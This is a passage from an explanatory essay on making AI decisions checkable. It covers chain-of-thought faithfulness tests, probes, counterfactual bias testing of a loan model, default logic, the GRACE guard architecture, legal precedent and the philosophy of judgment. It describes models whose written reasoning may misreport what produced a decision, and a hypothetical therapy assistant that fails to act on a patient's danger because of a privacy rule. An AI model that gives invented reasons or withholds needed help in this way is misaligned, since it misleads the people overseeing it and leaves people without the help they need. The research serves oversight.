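Counterfactual pairs test whether religion influenced a decision. Whether the written reasoning faithfully reports what produced the decision needs different tests, which change the reasoning instead of the application. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four, each aimed at one way in which the text could mislead:

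| Change to the written reasoning | What the test looks for |
|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for an answer | An answer that was settled before the reasoning ended |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | A model that ignores what it has written |
| Replace it with rows of dots | A benefit that comes only from extra computing time |
| Paraphrase it | Information hidden in the choice of words |

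One problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, if 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning. The model reached 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it clearly relied on the written reasoning.

The model's reliance on its reasoning varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing made little difference, so neither extra computing time nor information hidden in the wording seemed to explain the benefit of reasoning. The main model predated models trained specifically to reason, so these results may not hold for current systems.

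In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the first of these tests to find when newer models settle on an answer. They stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens.

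The average combines very different results. When the researchers ignored changes that soon reversed, the answer changed in about three quarters of problems with numeric answers, 37% of search tasks, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of tool choices. On three harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change. The study used fairly small models, and Datta and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

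Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning that comes after the answer is settled can still be faithful. The bank's model might work out immediately that debts take 15% of an applicant's income, and then write down the same calculation. Removing the text wouldn't change the decision, but the text would still accurately report the model's calculation.

The opposite error matters more to the bank. A model can rely completely on its written reasoning even when a forbidden fact shaped that reasoning. In the janitor's case, the suspicion of fraud may well have caused the rejection. Altering the passage about suspected fraud might then change the decision, so the response would pass a test of reliance even though race had led the model to write that passage.

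The bank could separate these routes by swapping the reasoning between the two versions of an application. Chiappa and Gillam set out the calculation for any cause that acts both directly and through an intermediate step. Here the intermediate step is the written reasoning. Suppose the bank finds these approval rates:

| Application | Reasoning written for | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Christian version | Christian version | 64% |
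| Hindu version | Christian version | 65% |
| Hindu version | Hindu version | 67% |

Changing the application but keeping the original reasoning raises approvals by 1 point, which is the effect that bypasses the text. Changing the reasoning as well adds 2 points, which is the effect through the text. The calculation fails if the reasoning names the applicant's religion, because the original reasoning would then contradict the changed application.

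### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can read a model's activations to see when a decision forms, without interrupting the model. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would call a tool. In some cases the probe predicted correctly before the model had written any reasoning, which fits the stable tool choices that Datta and colleagues found. A probe shows only that the information is present, but Esakkiraja and colleagues also edited the activations, and their results suggest that this early signal helps cause the choice.

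Models do not always decide early. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed the reasoning of a model that could either act or abstain. The probe was given random pairs of cases, one where the model went on to act and one where it abstained. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, it ranked only 64% to 68% of pairs correctly, about as well as a prediction from the text alone (63%). At the end of the reasoning, it ranked 98% correctly. But a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written, so its agreement with the text is poor evidence that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it.

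A probe can also miss information that is there. In *Reasoning Theater*, linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at predicting the final answer, while probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded. If the bank's engineers can't find religion in the model's activations, their probe may have missed it. Even a successful probe may only be detecting information from the application that didn't affect the decision. To show that the model used religion, the engineers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the decision, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and Sun and colleagues did for the right answer to a problem.

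Such interventions can detect influence that counterfactual pairs miss. If an applicant's finances and religion would each be enough for approval, changing the religion in the application won't flip the decision. Removing religion from the activations might still lower the model's score for "approve", which would be evidence that religion had played a part. That evidence matters only if the bank has adopted the strictest standard, which forbids religion from playing any part.

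### What a passed test shows

Suppose the bank's model is deterministic and the bank finds no flips in 2,500 independent pairs. If the true flip rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.12%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Up to about 120 decisions in 100,000 could still depend on religion. This limit applies only to the factor the bank changed and to applications like those it sampled. Pairs made from slight variations on one application wouldn't be independent, so they would be much weaker evidence.

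A model that answers partly at random will almost never produce 2,500 pairs without a flip, so if it passes, that usually means only that the test found no significant imbalance. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that, with 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.1% and a fifth of the pairs flipping, a gap must be about 4.6 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The same test would miss a 3-point gap more often than not. When they repeated the loan study five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found an effect of gender every time but of minority ethnicity only twice.

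A factor that nobody proposes also goes untested. Even with a complete list, testers would still have to check combinations of factors, because religion might matter only for applicants from one postcode who want a loan for one purpose. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there are 190 pairs of factors and more than a million possible profiles. If religion affected the decision for only one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 2,500 applicants would have a 78% chance of including no affected applicants.

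Results from one task may also not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4 favored minority religions in loan decisions, but the bank can't assume that its model would treat religion the same way when setting credit limits. Arif and colleagues found strong demographic preferences in several models, including Gemma 2 9B, when they wrote debates and career advice. Arcuschin and colleagues later found no significant ones in Gemma 2 9B's loan decisions, although correcting for 281 factors made small effects hard to detect.

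Flawed edits can make the results misleading. In the religion example, the editing model produced a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, an unusual combination that might affect a decision for reasons unrelated to religion. An edit can also leave a contradiction, such as a Hindu applicant whose letter mentions singing in a church choir. Rejecting flawed edits makes the remaining tests more reliable, but factors that are hard to change alone then go untested. In the hiring task, the researchers had to drop a test of age because the edits that made candidates look older also gave them more experience. An employer forbidden to consider age would need a narrower edit, such as changing only a stated date of birth.

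## Specifying reasons, priorities and precedents

A test for religion checks for only one consideration, and someone must first think to forbid it. The bank could instead list the considerations the program may use, state what each one favours, and rank them for cases where they conflict. A program that reasoned only from this list would have no rule allowing it to consider religion.

Fixed rules work poorly for such a list. A therapist who follows the rule "never reveal where a patient is" can't send an ambulance to a patient in danger, and nobody can write every exception into the rule beforehand. A reason is more flexible, because a stronger one can outweigh it in one case and it can still count in other cases. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, imagine someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and sees a friend, Max, drowning in a canal on the way. The promise is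 still a reason to go to lunch, but the reason to rescue Max is stronger.

### Horty's default theory

Horty's logic of reasons builds on default logic, which computer scientists developed for conclusions that normally hold but have exceptions. A default theory has three parts, written ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩:

- *W* is the set of background facts, including which actions rule each other out.
- *D* is a set of default rules of the form *X* → *Y*, meaning that *X* is a reason for *Y*.
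- The symbol < is a priority order. If *δ* < *δ*′, rule *δ*′ takes priority over rule *δ*.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the robot will push someone in if it moves onto the part of the bridge where they are standing. The robot has two rules, to wait if a person is on the bridge (Wait) and to rescue anyone who is drowning (Rescue). Rescue has the higher priority. In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is blocking the robot's way, so the robot can't follow both rules.

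To find out what the robot ought to do, the logic considers each set of rules *S* that the robot might adopt. Relative to *S*, a rule is:

- triggered if *W* and the conclusions of *S* imply the rule's premise;
- conflicted if *W* and the conclusions of *S* imply that its conclusion is false;
- defeated if some triggered rule has a higher priority and a conclusion that, given *W*, contradicts its own;
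- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set is "proper" if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. In the hard case, both rules are triggered whatever the robot adopts, and the four possible sets give these results:

| Rules adopted | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Wait | Rescue | No |
| Wait | Rescue | Wait | None | No |
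| Rescue | Wait | Wait | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Both | Wait | None | No |

The only proper set contains just Rescue, so the robot ought to rescue the drowning person. Without the priority, the set containing just Wait would also be proper, and the robot could justify either action.

A priority order doesn't have to rank every pair of reasons. Nair and Horty discuss Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt that he ought to join the Free French and also that he ought to stay with his mother. His two reasons may not be comparable. Priorities can come from several sources. Information about penguins takes precedence over information about birds in general, a meteorologist's forecast over a passer-by's, and a colonel's order over a major's. Horty's theory also allows rules about priorities, so a designer can include the reasons for a ranking as well as the ranking.

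### Taking a rule out of play

Giving a reason a low priority, like giving it a low weight, does not exclude it. If the bank's program had a rule favouring approval for members of a religion with a good repayment record, that rule would decide any case in which no other rule opposed it, even if it had the lowest priority.

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) extends the theory to Raz's exclusionary reasons. It names rules, so that the conclusion of one rule can be about another. It also changes the definition of "triggered" so that a rule whose premise holds is not triggered if the program has concluded that the rule is out. The bank could then add an excluding rule that if the decision concerns a loan, the religion rule is out. The definition does not compare the two rules' priorities, which fits Raz's view that an exclusion prevails regardless of strength. When the same program books a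 meeting, the premise of the excluding rule is false, and a rule about religious holidays can apply as usual.

An exclusion can itself be excluded. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael says that Eric is unreliable. Rachael's statement excludes Eric's statement as a reason without suggesting that Tweety is not a bird. If Susan then says that Rachael is unreliable, Eric's statement counts again. A designer can use the same structure to lift an exclusion in listed circumstances, such as a threat to life.

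Adams distinguishes undercutting, as with an unreliable witness, from exclusion, as with a forbidden consideration, but the logic treats them alike. The two differ there only in the premise of the rule that removes a reason. New evidence could overturn the premise "Eric is unreliable", but no evidence about repayment could change the fact that a decision concerns a loan. *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) compares Horty's framework with two other logics of reasons and finds it broader, because it covers which reasons to consider as well as how strong they are.

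### The three modules of GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose putting such a logic around an existing AI agent. Their design, GRACE, divides each decision among three modules:

1. The moral module identifies the morally relevant facts, applies the rules and produces a list of permitted types of action, such as "report a risk of harm".
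2. The decision-making module contains the original agent, which may be a language model. It chooses a specific action, such as calling a particular number, that serves its goal and belongs to a permitted type.
3. The guard checks the proposed action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permitted type.

A "moral advisor", who may be a user, an overseer or a committee of experts, corrects the system when it acts wrongly.

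Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. The first, Privacy, is to protect sensitive data, and the second, Wishes, is to follow a patient's explicit wishes. If a patient asked the assistant to send their notes to a sister, Privacy would be a reason to withhold the notes and Wishes a reason to send them. Wishes has the higher priority, so the assistant would have to send them.

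A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, which triggers Privacy, and the message expresses no wish, so the moral module permits only protecting the data. The assistant can't tell anyone where the patient is, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. In response, the moral module adds a third rule, Harm, and ranks it above Privacy.

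| Message | Triggered rules | Permitted types of action |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself", before the correction | Privacy | Protect the location |
| The same message, after the correction | Privacy, Harm | Report the risk |
| The same message with a request not to intervene, after the correction | Privacy, Wishes, Harm | Report the risk, or follow the wish |

In the last case, Harm defeats Privacy, but no priority settles the conflict between Harm and Wishes. The decision-making module has to choose between them, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is and whether an intervention would work. If it decides to report the risk and proposes a phone call, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

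The hardest choice in the example therefore falls to the module whose reasoning nobody has specified. The advisor could prevent this by also ranking Harm above Wishes. Less obviously, Privacy remains defeated even if the assistant decides not to report the risk, because the definition of defeat requires only that Harm be triggered and outrank Privacy. An assistant that followed the patient's wish would then have no duty to protect the patient's location, although it could easily do both. The guard allows any action that fits at least one permitted type, so the three rules, though sensible, might let the assistant give the location to an advertiser, which nobody intended.

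### What GRACE constrains

The moral module derives every conclusion from listed facts and rules. Its explanation is faithful because the derivation it reports is the computation that produced the list of permitted actions. In the decision-making module, GRACE restricts which actions the original agent can take, but not the agent's internal steps.

In the bank's discretionary band, the moral module might permit both approval and refusal. A language model in the decision-making module could then choose between them because of the applicant's religion, and the guard would accept either choice. Jahn and colleagues mention that the moral module could hide some information from the decision-making module, which would help. The bank could hide religion and anything that reveals it, but it would then face the same difficulties as with information-flow labels.

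The evidence that GRACE works is still thin. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for agents trained by reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are building a full version. They plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce the agent's performance, how reliably it follows them, and whether it can learn from real human overseers. The strength of the guard's guarantee will depend on the task, because a program can look up an emergency number exactly but may only be able to estimate whether an action will protect a patient from harm.

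### Corrections that name a reason

The therapy assistant learned its third rule from a correction that said both what it should have done and why. Baum and colleagues set out the procedure for their delivery robot. When the robot acts wrongly, a judge returns a pair (*φ*, *X*), meaning that the robot should have done *φ* because of *X*. The robot then updates its theory in two steps:

1. It adds the rule *X* → *φ* if it doesn't already have it.
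2. It ranks that rule above every rule in the set it was following.

Suppose the robot has both rules but no priority between them. In the hard case it picks one at random, waits, and lets the person drown. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot then ranks Rescue above Wait, which settles every later conflict between the two. The robot would have learned from a numerical penalty that waiting was bad in this case, but not which fact made it bad.

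In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a working version of the robot and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. Blocking individual moves is enough to stop the robot from pushing anyone, but a rescue takes a series of moves, so the robot can use a network trained for rescues. In the first experiments, the robot learned reasons from corrections and acted on the obligations it derived from those reasons. Dargasz also reports limitations in the design and the implementation.

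The judge in these experiments was a program with its own rules. The results therefore show that a robot can learn a set of reasons from a source that already has one, but not that it could learn them from people, who may disagree. If one person ranked Rescue above Wait and another did the opposite, each rule would outrank the other, which a priority order does not allow. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent corrections to future work.

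The judge also responds only to wrong actions. If a robot stopped at the bridge for an irrelevant reason while a person happened to be on it, the judge would not correct the robot. Likewise, a bank that corrected only bad lending decisions would miss an approval based on religion if the applicant's finances also justified it. Someone could still find the bad reason by reading the list of rules, which isn't possible with an ordinary language model.

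The order of cases also affects what the system learns. The therapy assistant made its mistake when the patient had expressed no wish, so the advisor's correction led it to rank Harm above Privacy only. If the patient had asked it in that first message not to intervene, the same correction, given for the same reason, would have led it to rank Harm above Wishes too.

The logic also does not ensure that a ranking is right. Dargasz considers a robot that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, and so pushes one person into the water to save another. Dargasz writes that this robot is "arguably" reasoning soundly. Many people would reject the ranking, even though the action follows from it.

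### Two models of precedent

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States have long drawn general guidance from decisions in particular cases. A court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's account, in which a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct.

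For example, suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property and a court orders the recipient to return it, even though the recipient acted in good faith. A later court might let another recipient keep such a gift because they had already used it as security for a loan. It could not do so for good faith alone, since the first court had weighed good faith and found it insufficient.

Horty turned this idea into formal models that describe a case by its factors, each of which favours one side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that in the result model, a precedent binds only if every difference between the two cases makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won. The reason model also uses the reason the court gave. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents each precedent in this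 model by its facts, its outcome and a reason made up of factors that favour the winning side.

Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent that had factors *P* for the plaintiff and *Q* for the defendant, and the court's reason was *R*, which is some or all of *P*. A new case has factors *P*′ for the plaintiff and *Q*′ for the defendant. If the existing precedents are consistent, this one requires a decision for the plaintiff when:

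- result model: *P*′ includes all of *P*, and *Q*′ includes nothing outside *Q*;
- reason model: *P*′ includes all of *R*, and *Q*′ includes nothing outside *Q*.

The two conditions are the same if the court's reason includes every factor that favoured the plaintiff.

In a trade-secret dispute, the defendant obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff. The plaintiff had taken security measures, but the information was also available elsewhere. The court decided for the plaintiff because of the deception. In a later case, the facts are the same except that the plaintiff took no security measures. This case is weaker for the plaintiff than the precedent, so under the result model the court may decide either way. Under the reason model it must decide for the plaintiff, because the first court held that deception alone outweighed the information's availability elsewhere.

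In the table, *d*₂ means that competitors could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁, *d*₁ | Open | Plaintiff |
| *p*₁, *p*₂ | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| *p*₂, *d*₁ | Open | Open |
| *p*₁, *p*₂, *d*₁, *d*₂ | Open | Open |

The reason model settles more cases, but it relies on the stated reason. If a language model approved a loan because of the applicant's religion but cited a long job history, the reason model would make the invented reason binding on later applications. The result model uses only the facts and the outcome, so it is safer when nobody has shown that the written reasoning is faithful.

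### What precedents add to priorities

Precedents can leave open a case that a ranking of single rules would decide. Suppose one court holds that deception outweighs the defendant's factor *d*₁, and another holds that it outweighs *d*₂. Both models leave open a new case that has deception, *d*₁ and *d*₂. A default theory that ranked the deception rule above the rules for *d*₁ and *d*₂ would decide for the plaintiff, because the deception rule would defeat each opposing rule separately.

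Comparing each reason separately with the reasons against it can give the wrong answer. Nair and Horty describe a man who would rather not make an inconvenient trip to a relative's wedding. The chance to see one of his two aunts there would not change his mind, but the chance to see both would. A designer could add "seeing both aunts" as a further reason with a higher priority. But Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how the priority of a combined reason depends on the priorities of its parts.

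A checker that enforces precedents can also catch inconsistent decisions that a filter on single outputs misses, because it compares each new decision with earlier ones. Suppose the bank approves an applicant of religion A in the discretionary band and stores the decision as a precedent. Both models would then require the system to approve an applicant of religion B with exactly the same factors. But no precedent governs the first decision of each kind, so religion could still determine which precedent the bank sets. The system could also avoid a precedent by finding a factor against the second applicant that it had not looked for in the first applicant's file.

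Precedents may also conflict, with one requiring a decision for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* uses the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts to resolve such conflicts. A bank could similarly let a recent decision by its credit committee override an older one by a branch manager.

### Where the factors come from

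All of these methods start from facts that somebody has already labelled. Baum and colleagues assume that the robot knows whether a person is drowning and which moves could begin a rescue. GRACE leaves the choice of reasons to its advisor. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the person in charge of an agent should set its norms before it acts, inspect the results and refine the norms. That person would have to answer for what the agent does even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

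A list of factors can also leave out how the factors relate to each other. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Precedential Constraint*, criticise models that weigh whole cases and ignore the separate issues within them. In the trade-secret example, the information's availability elsewhere bears on whether it was secret, while deception bears on how the defendant got it. If the plaintiff has to prove both secrecy and wrongdoing, strong evidence of deception can't make up for a lack of secrecy, so a model that lets one factor outweigh the other misrepresents the dispute.

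Somebody also has to decide which factors a text contains. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, treat this as a separate step before any precedent applies. For instance, a plaintiff may have told two or two hundred outsiders about a secret, and the court must decide whether that counts as disclosing it.

Which later cases a precedent covers also depends on how generally its facts are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a court held a manufacturer liable after someone fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. If the relevant factor is that the product was a drink, the precedent does not apply to clothing, but it may if the factor is that the product was an article for human use.

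If the bank uses a language model to label applications, religion can influence the decision at this step. The model might describe a gap in one applicant's employment as a career break and the same gap in another's as unstable work, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the janitor's income. The logic would then apply permitted rules correctly to biased labels. But separating out the labelling makes it easier to test, because the bank could run counterfactual pairs through that step alone and compare two short lists of factors instead of two pages of reasoning.

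### Reasons that change sides

Both models of precedent assume that a factor always favours the same side. Nair and Horty give a medical example where this fails. Two symptoms are each a reason to prescribe a drug, because each suggests a disease the drug treats. Together, they suggest a third disease, for which the drug is not appropriate. Similarly, a high income normally favours approving a loan, but a very high income reported by a janitor may suggest that the application is false.

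A default theory can represent the change with two more rules. One makes the combination a reason for refusal, and the other stops the ordinary income rule from applying when the combination is present. A model of precedent would need a new factor, such as "income implausible for the job". *Reasons as Defaults* also applies the logic to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's argument that such changes count against general moral principles. But neither a default theory nor a model of precedent provides a way to discover the combination. If nobody anticipates it, a system that learns from corrections will add the missing rule only after deciding at least one case wrongly.

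## Whether judgment can be specified

A bank can use a logic of reasons to decide what to do about an applicant with unstable income, but someone first has to recognise that the income is unstable. The bank could define "unstable", but the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that such definitions always leave some question about how to apply them, and that people then depend on an ability that no rule can give them. How much this limits a designer depends on what "specify" means.

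### Kant's regress

Kant's argument is in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, at A132–134/B171–174 in the standard page numbering. Kant treats the understanding as the capacity for rules, and judgment as the capacity to tell whether a particular thing falls under a given rule. The argument has five steps:

1. A rule is general, so it covers cases that it does not name.
2. To apply it, a person has to recognise whether the case in front of them falls under it.
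3. If a further rule guided that recognition, the person would have to apply the further rule too, which takes another act of recognition.
4. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules before acting.
5. People do apply rules, so at some point they recognise a case without a further rule to guide them.

Suppose the bank refuses applicants with unstable income, and a musician applies. The bank defines income as unstable if the best month of the past year brought in more than twice as much as the worst. A clerk then has to decide whether a tax refund counts as income. A third rule could settle refunds, but the next applicant may have received a gift from a parent. Each new rule can make hard cases rarer, and the bank may reasonably stop adding rules when few are left. Kant's point is only that somebody will still have to apply the last rule without a further rule for how to apply it.

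Kant concluded that people can practise judgment but can't learn it from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still apply them badly. Examples sharpen judgment, although they seldom fit a rule exactly. Kant made an exception for the most basic concepts of thought, whose proper cases he thought philosophy should identify in advance. The exception doesn't cover a concept like unstable income.

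In all of this, the rule is given and the person has to decide whether the case falls under it. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), also described the reverse, where someone has the case and must find a rule for it. The therapy assistant's advisor did this by supplying a rule about harm when a privacy rule left a patient in danger.

### What Carroll and Wittgenstein add

Writing everything down doesn't end the regress, even when nothing about the case is unclear. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Carroll, 1895) shows why. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It doesn't yet accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles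 write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each premise he adds requires another in the same way, and months later his notebook is nearly full.

Nobody published a reply to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*), but it is now a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual reading, that Achilles should have insisted on a rule of inference instead of another premise. A reasoner believes a premise but carries out a rule of inference. Lean's kernel avoids the Tortoise's problem because it simply carries out its rules.

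Kant's regress concerns whether a case falls under a rule, and Carroll's concerns the step from accepted premises to a conclusion. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a third difficulty, about what the rule is. A pupil learns to add 2 and continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When told to go on in the same way, the pupil thinks that this *is* the same way. The numbers up to 1,000 fit both the teacher's rule and a rule of adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too.

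This problem is familiar in machine learning, because any finite set of training examples fits many rules that differ on new cases. Wittgenstein argued that people can still grasp a rule without interpreting it, since if every application needed an interpretation, no interpretation would ever be enough. They show that they grasp the rule by how they apply it from case to case, within a practice where others can correct them.

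### Four ways to specify judgment

As Wittgenstein's conclusion suggests, a trained system can apply a rule without consulting another one, and this is the best reply to the claim that the regress rules out machine judgment. Suppose the bank trains a network on 10,000 files that its staff have marked "stable" or "unstable". Given the musician's file, the network performs a fixed series of calculations and produces a label. It doesn't look up a definition of income, and it doesn't need a rule for using its weights, because the computer simply runs the calculations. If the regress ruled out judgment in machines, it would also rule it out in brains.

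The reply leaves open whether the label is right. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke pointed out that people's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, so a disposition can't by itself settle what a rule requires. Likewise, the network's weights determine its output about the musician but not what that output ought to be.

"Specify" can mean at least four things here, and the regress affects them differently.

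| Way of specifying | What the bank would have | What the regress shows |
|---|---|---|
| By rule | A written definition of unstable income | Someone will have to apply the last clause without a further rule |
| By decided cases | A file of past decisions | Someone still has to judge which past case the new one resembles |
| By test | A score to reach on cases that experts have labelled | The bank can set the test, but the experts must use judgment to label the cases |
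| By mechanism | The weights of a trained network | Nothing, because the network runs without consulting a rule |

The regress applies fully to the first. It applies to the second as soon as the bank wants past cases to guide a new decision, and the reason model of precedent doesn't avoid it, because somebody must say which factors a case contains. Tests and mechanisms avoid the regress but give the bank less than it wants. A network that classifies incomes well has judgment in the fourth sense, but nobody can tell from its weights or a passing score whether it is relying on religion.

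### Whether good judgment follows any code

The regress shows that a person must apply some rule unaided, but this would be true even of a perfect code, so it doesn't show that the rules themselves are incomplete. John McDowell made that stronger claim in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), arguing that however carefully someone tries to write down what a good person would do, cases will turn up in which following the code mechanically seems wrong. On this view, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which no set of principles captures. McDowell used Wittgenstein to argue against the idea that consistent behaviour must be guided by a principle that can be stated.

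Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave probably the best reply in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words like "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely agree with each other. They must therefore have picked up some pattern in the facts, which someone could in principle describe.

The reply rebuts the claim that there is nothing to describe, but the description might be billions of numbers long. A designer would then have a mechanism that exercises judgment but still be unable to write that judgment down as guidance, which for practical purposes is close to McDowell's view. McDowell's claim also doesn't cover how often a code fails, and a code that gets one loan in a thousand wrong may be better than a loan officer who gets fifty wrong.

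Jonathan Dancy argues that a consideration's force depends on its context, so moral thought doesn't rest on general principles about what is a reason for what. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but it is no reason at all if the friend stole the book from a library. Similarly, for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, an object's looking red is a reason to believe that it's blue.

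But general rules can allow the same fact to count for an action in one case and against it in another, as they do in Horty's default theory. Dancy can answer that exceptions have exceptions (perhaps the library later told the friend to keep the book) and that nobody has shown that the list of exceptions ends. This is a serious problem for a bank that wants to write down everything that bears on a loan, but a much smaller one for the rule about religion. That rule is a decision about which facts the bank will act on, so it doesn't have to be a true generalisation about how religion matters elsewhere.

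### Calculation and judgment

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that what computers do isn't judgment at all. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He argued that human understanding comes from having a body, growing up among people and living with what one has done, and that a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He therefore thought that computers ought not to make certain decisions, even if they could.

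This argument mixes two claims. One is that machines lack some knowledge that judges have. McCarthy's question is fair if that is the claim, and tests can look for the gap. Language models have now learned from an enormous record of what people say about their own lives, a development Weizenbaum could not have foreseen. The other claim is that only a fellow human being should hold this kind of authority over people. Test scores have no bearing on that claim, because it is an objection to handing over the decision and would apply even to a system that reasoned perfectly.

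Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes "reckoning", the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which requires deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A system with judgment would know the difference between its representations and the world they are about, and would hold itself answerable to the world. Smith argues that neither older AI nor deep learning has judgment, but he does not rule out that a machine could have it.

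One part of this can be tested, namely whether a system distinguishes what an application says from what is true. Claude Sonnet 4 doubted the janitor's income in one version of the loan application and praised it in the other. A system that made the distinction would have asked for a payslip, which an agent with the right tools can do. Nobody has a comparable test for commitment. A bank could reasonably settle for a system that checks payslips, though Smith would call that very good reckoning rather than judgment.

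Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even if an AI system predicted exactly how a good judge would decide a case, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not the kind of rationale a judgment needs. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* reports that much writing on AI and law instead assumes that a system which produces the same decisions and arguments as a judge could replace the judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that the same ruling can rest on good or bad grounds, as the example of a loan approval based on religion shows. Whether a particular model relies on syntax or on something closer to the legal point depends on its internal computation, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

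### Principles that models read differently

Developers of language models now write long documents describing how their models should behave, so researchers can measure how far a written principle settles a case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use. They then had models write requests for which no response could fully satisfy both values in a pair. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%.

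Twelve models from four companies answered about 300,000 requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of them.

Models from different companies may differ because their developers want different things, so five OpenAI models trained on the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec, are a better test. By a majority vote of three evaluator models, all five broke the Spec on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In some of these cases, the Spec required models both to assume good intentions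 and to avoid enabling harm, so refusing broke the first principle and helping broke the second.

A contradiction between two principles is a drafting fault, and a ranking could fix it. The evaluators' own disagreements are closer to Kant's problem. All three read the same document and the same answers. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Any two of them agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, or 72.3% on average. Evaluators who objected at these rates but at random would agree about 52% of the time, so the share of possible agreement beyond chance was

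(72.3 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42.

This statistic, Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

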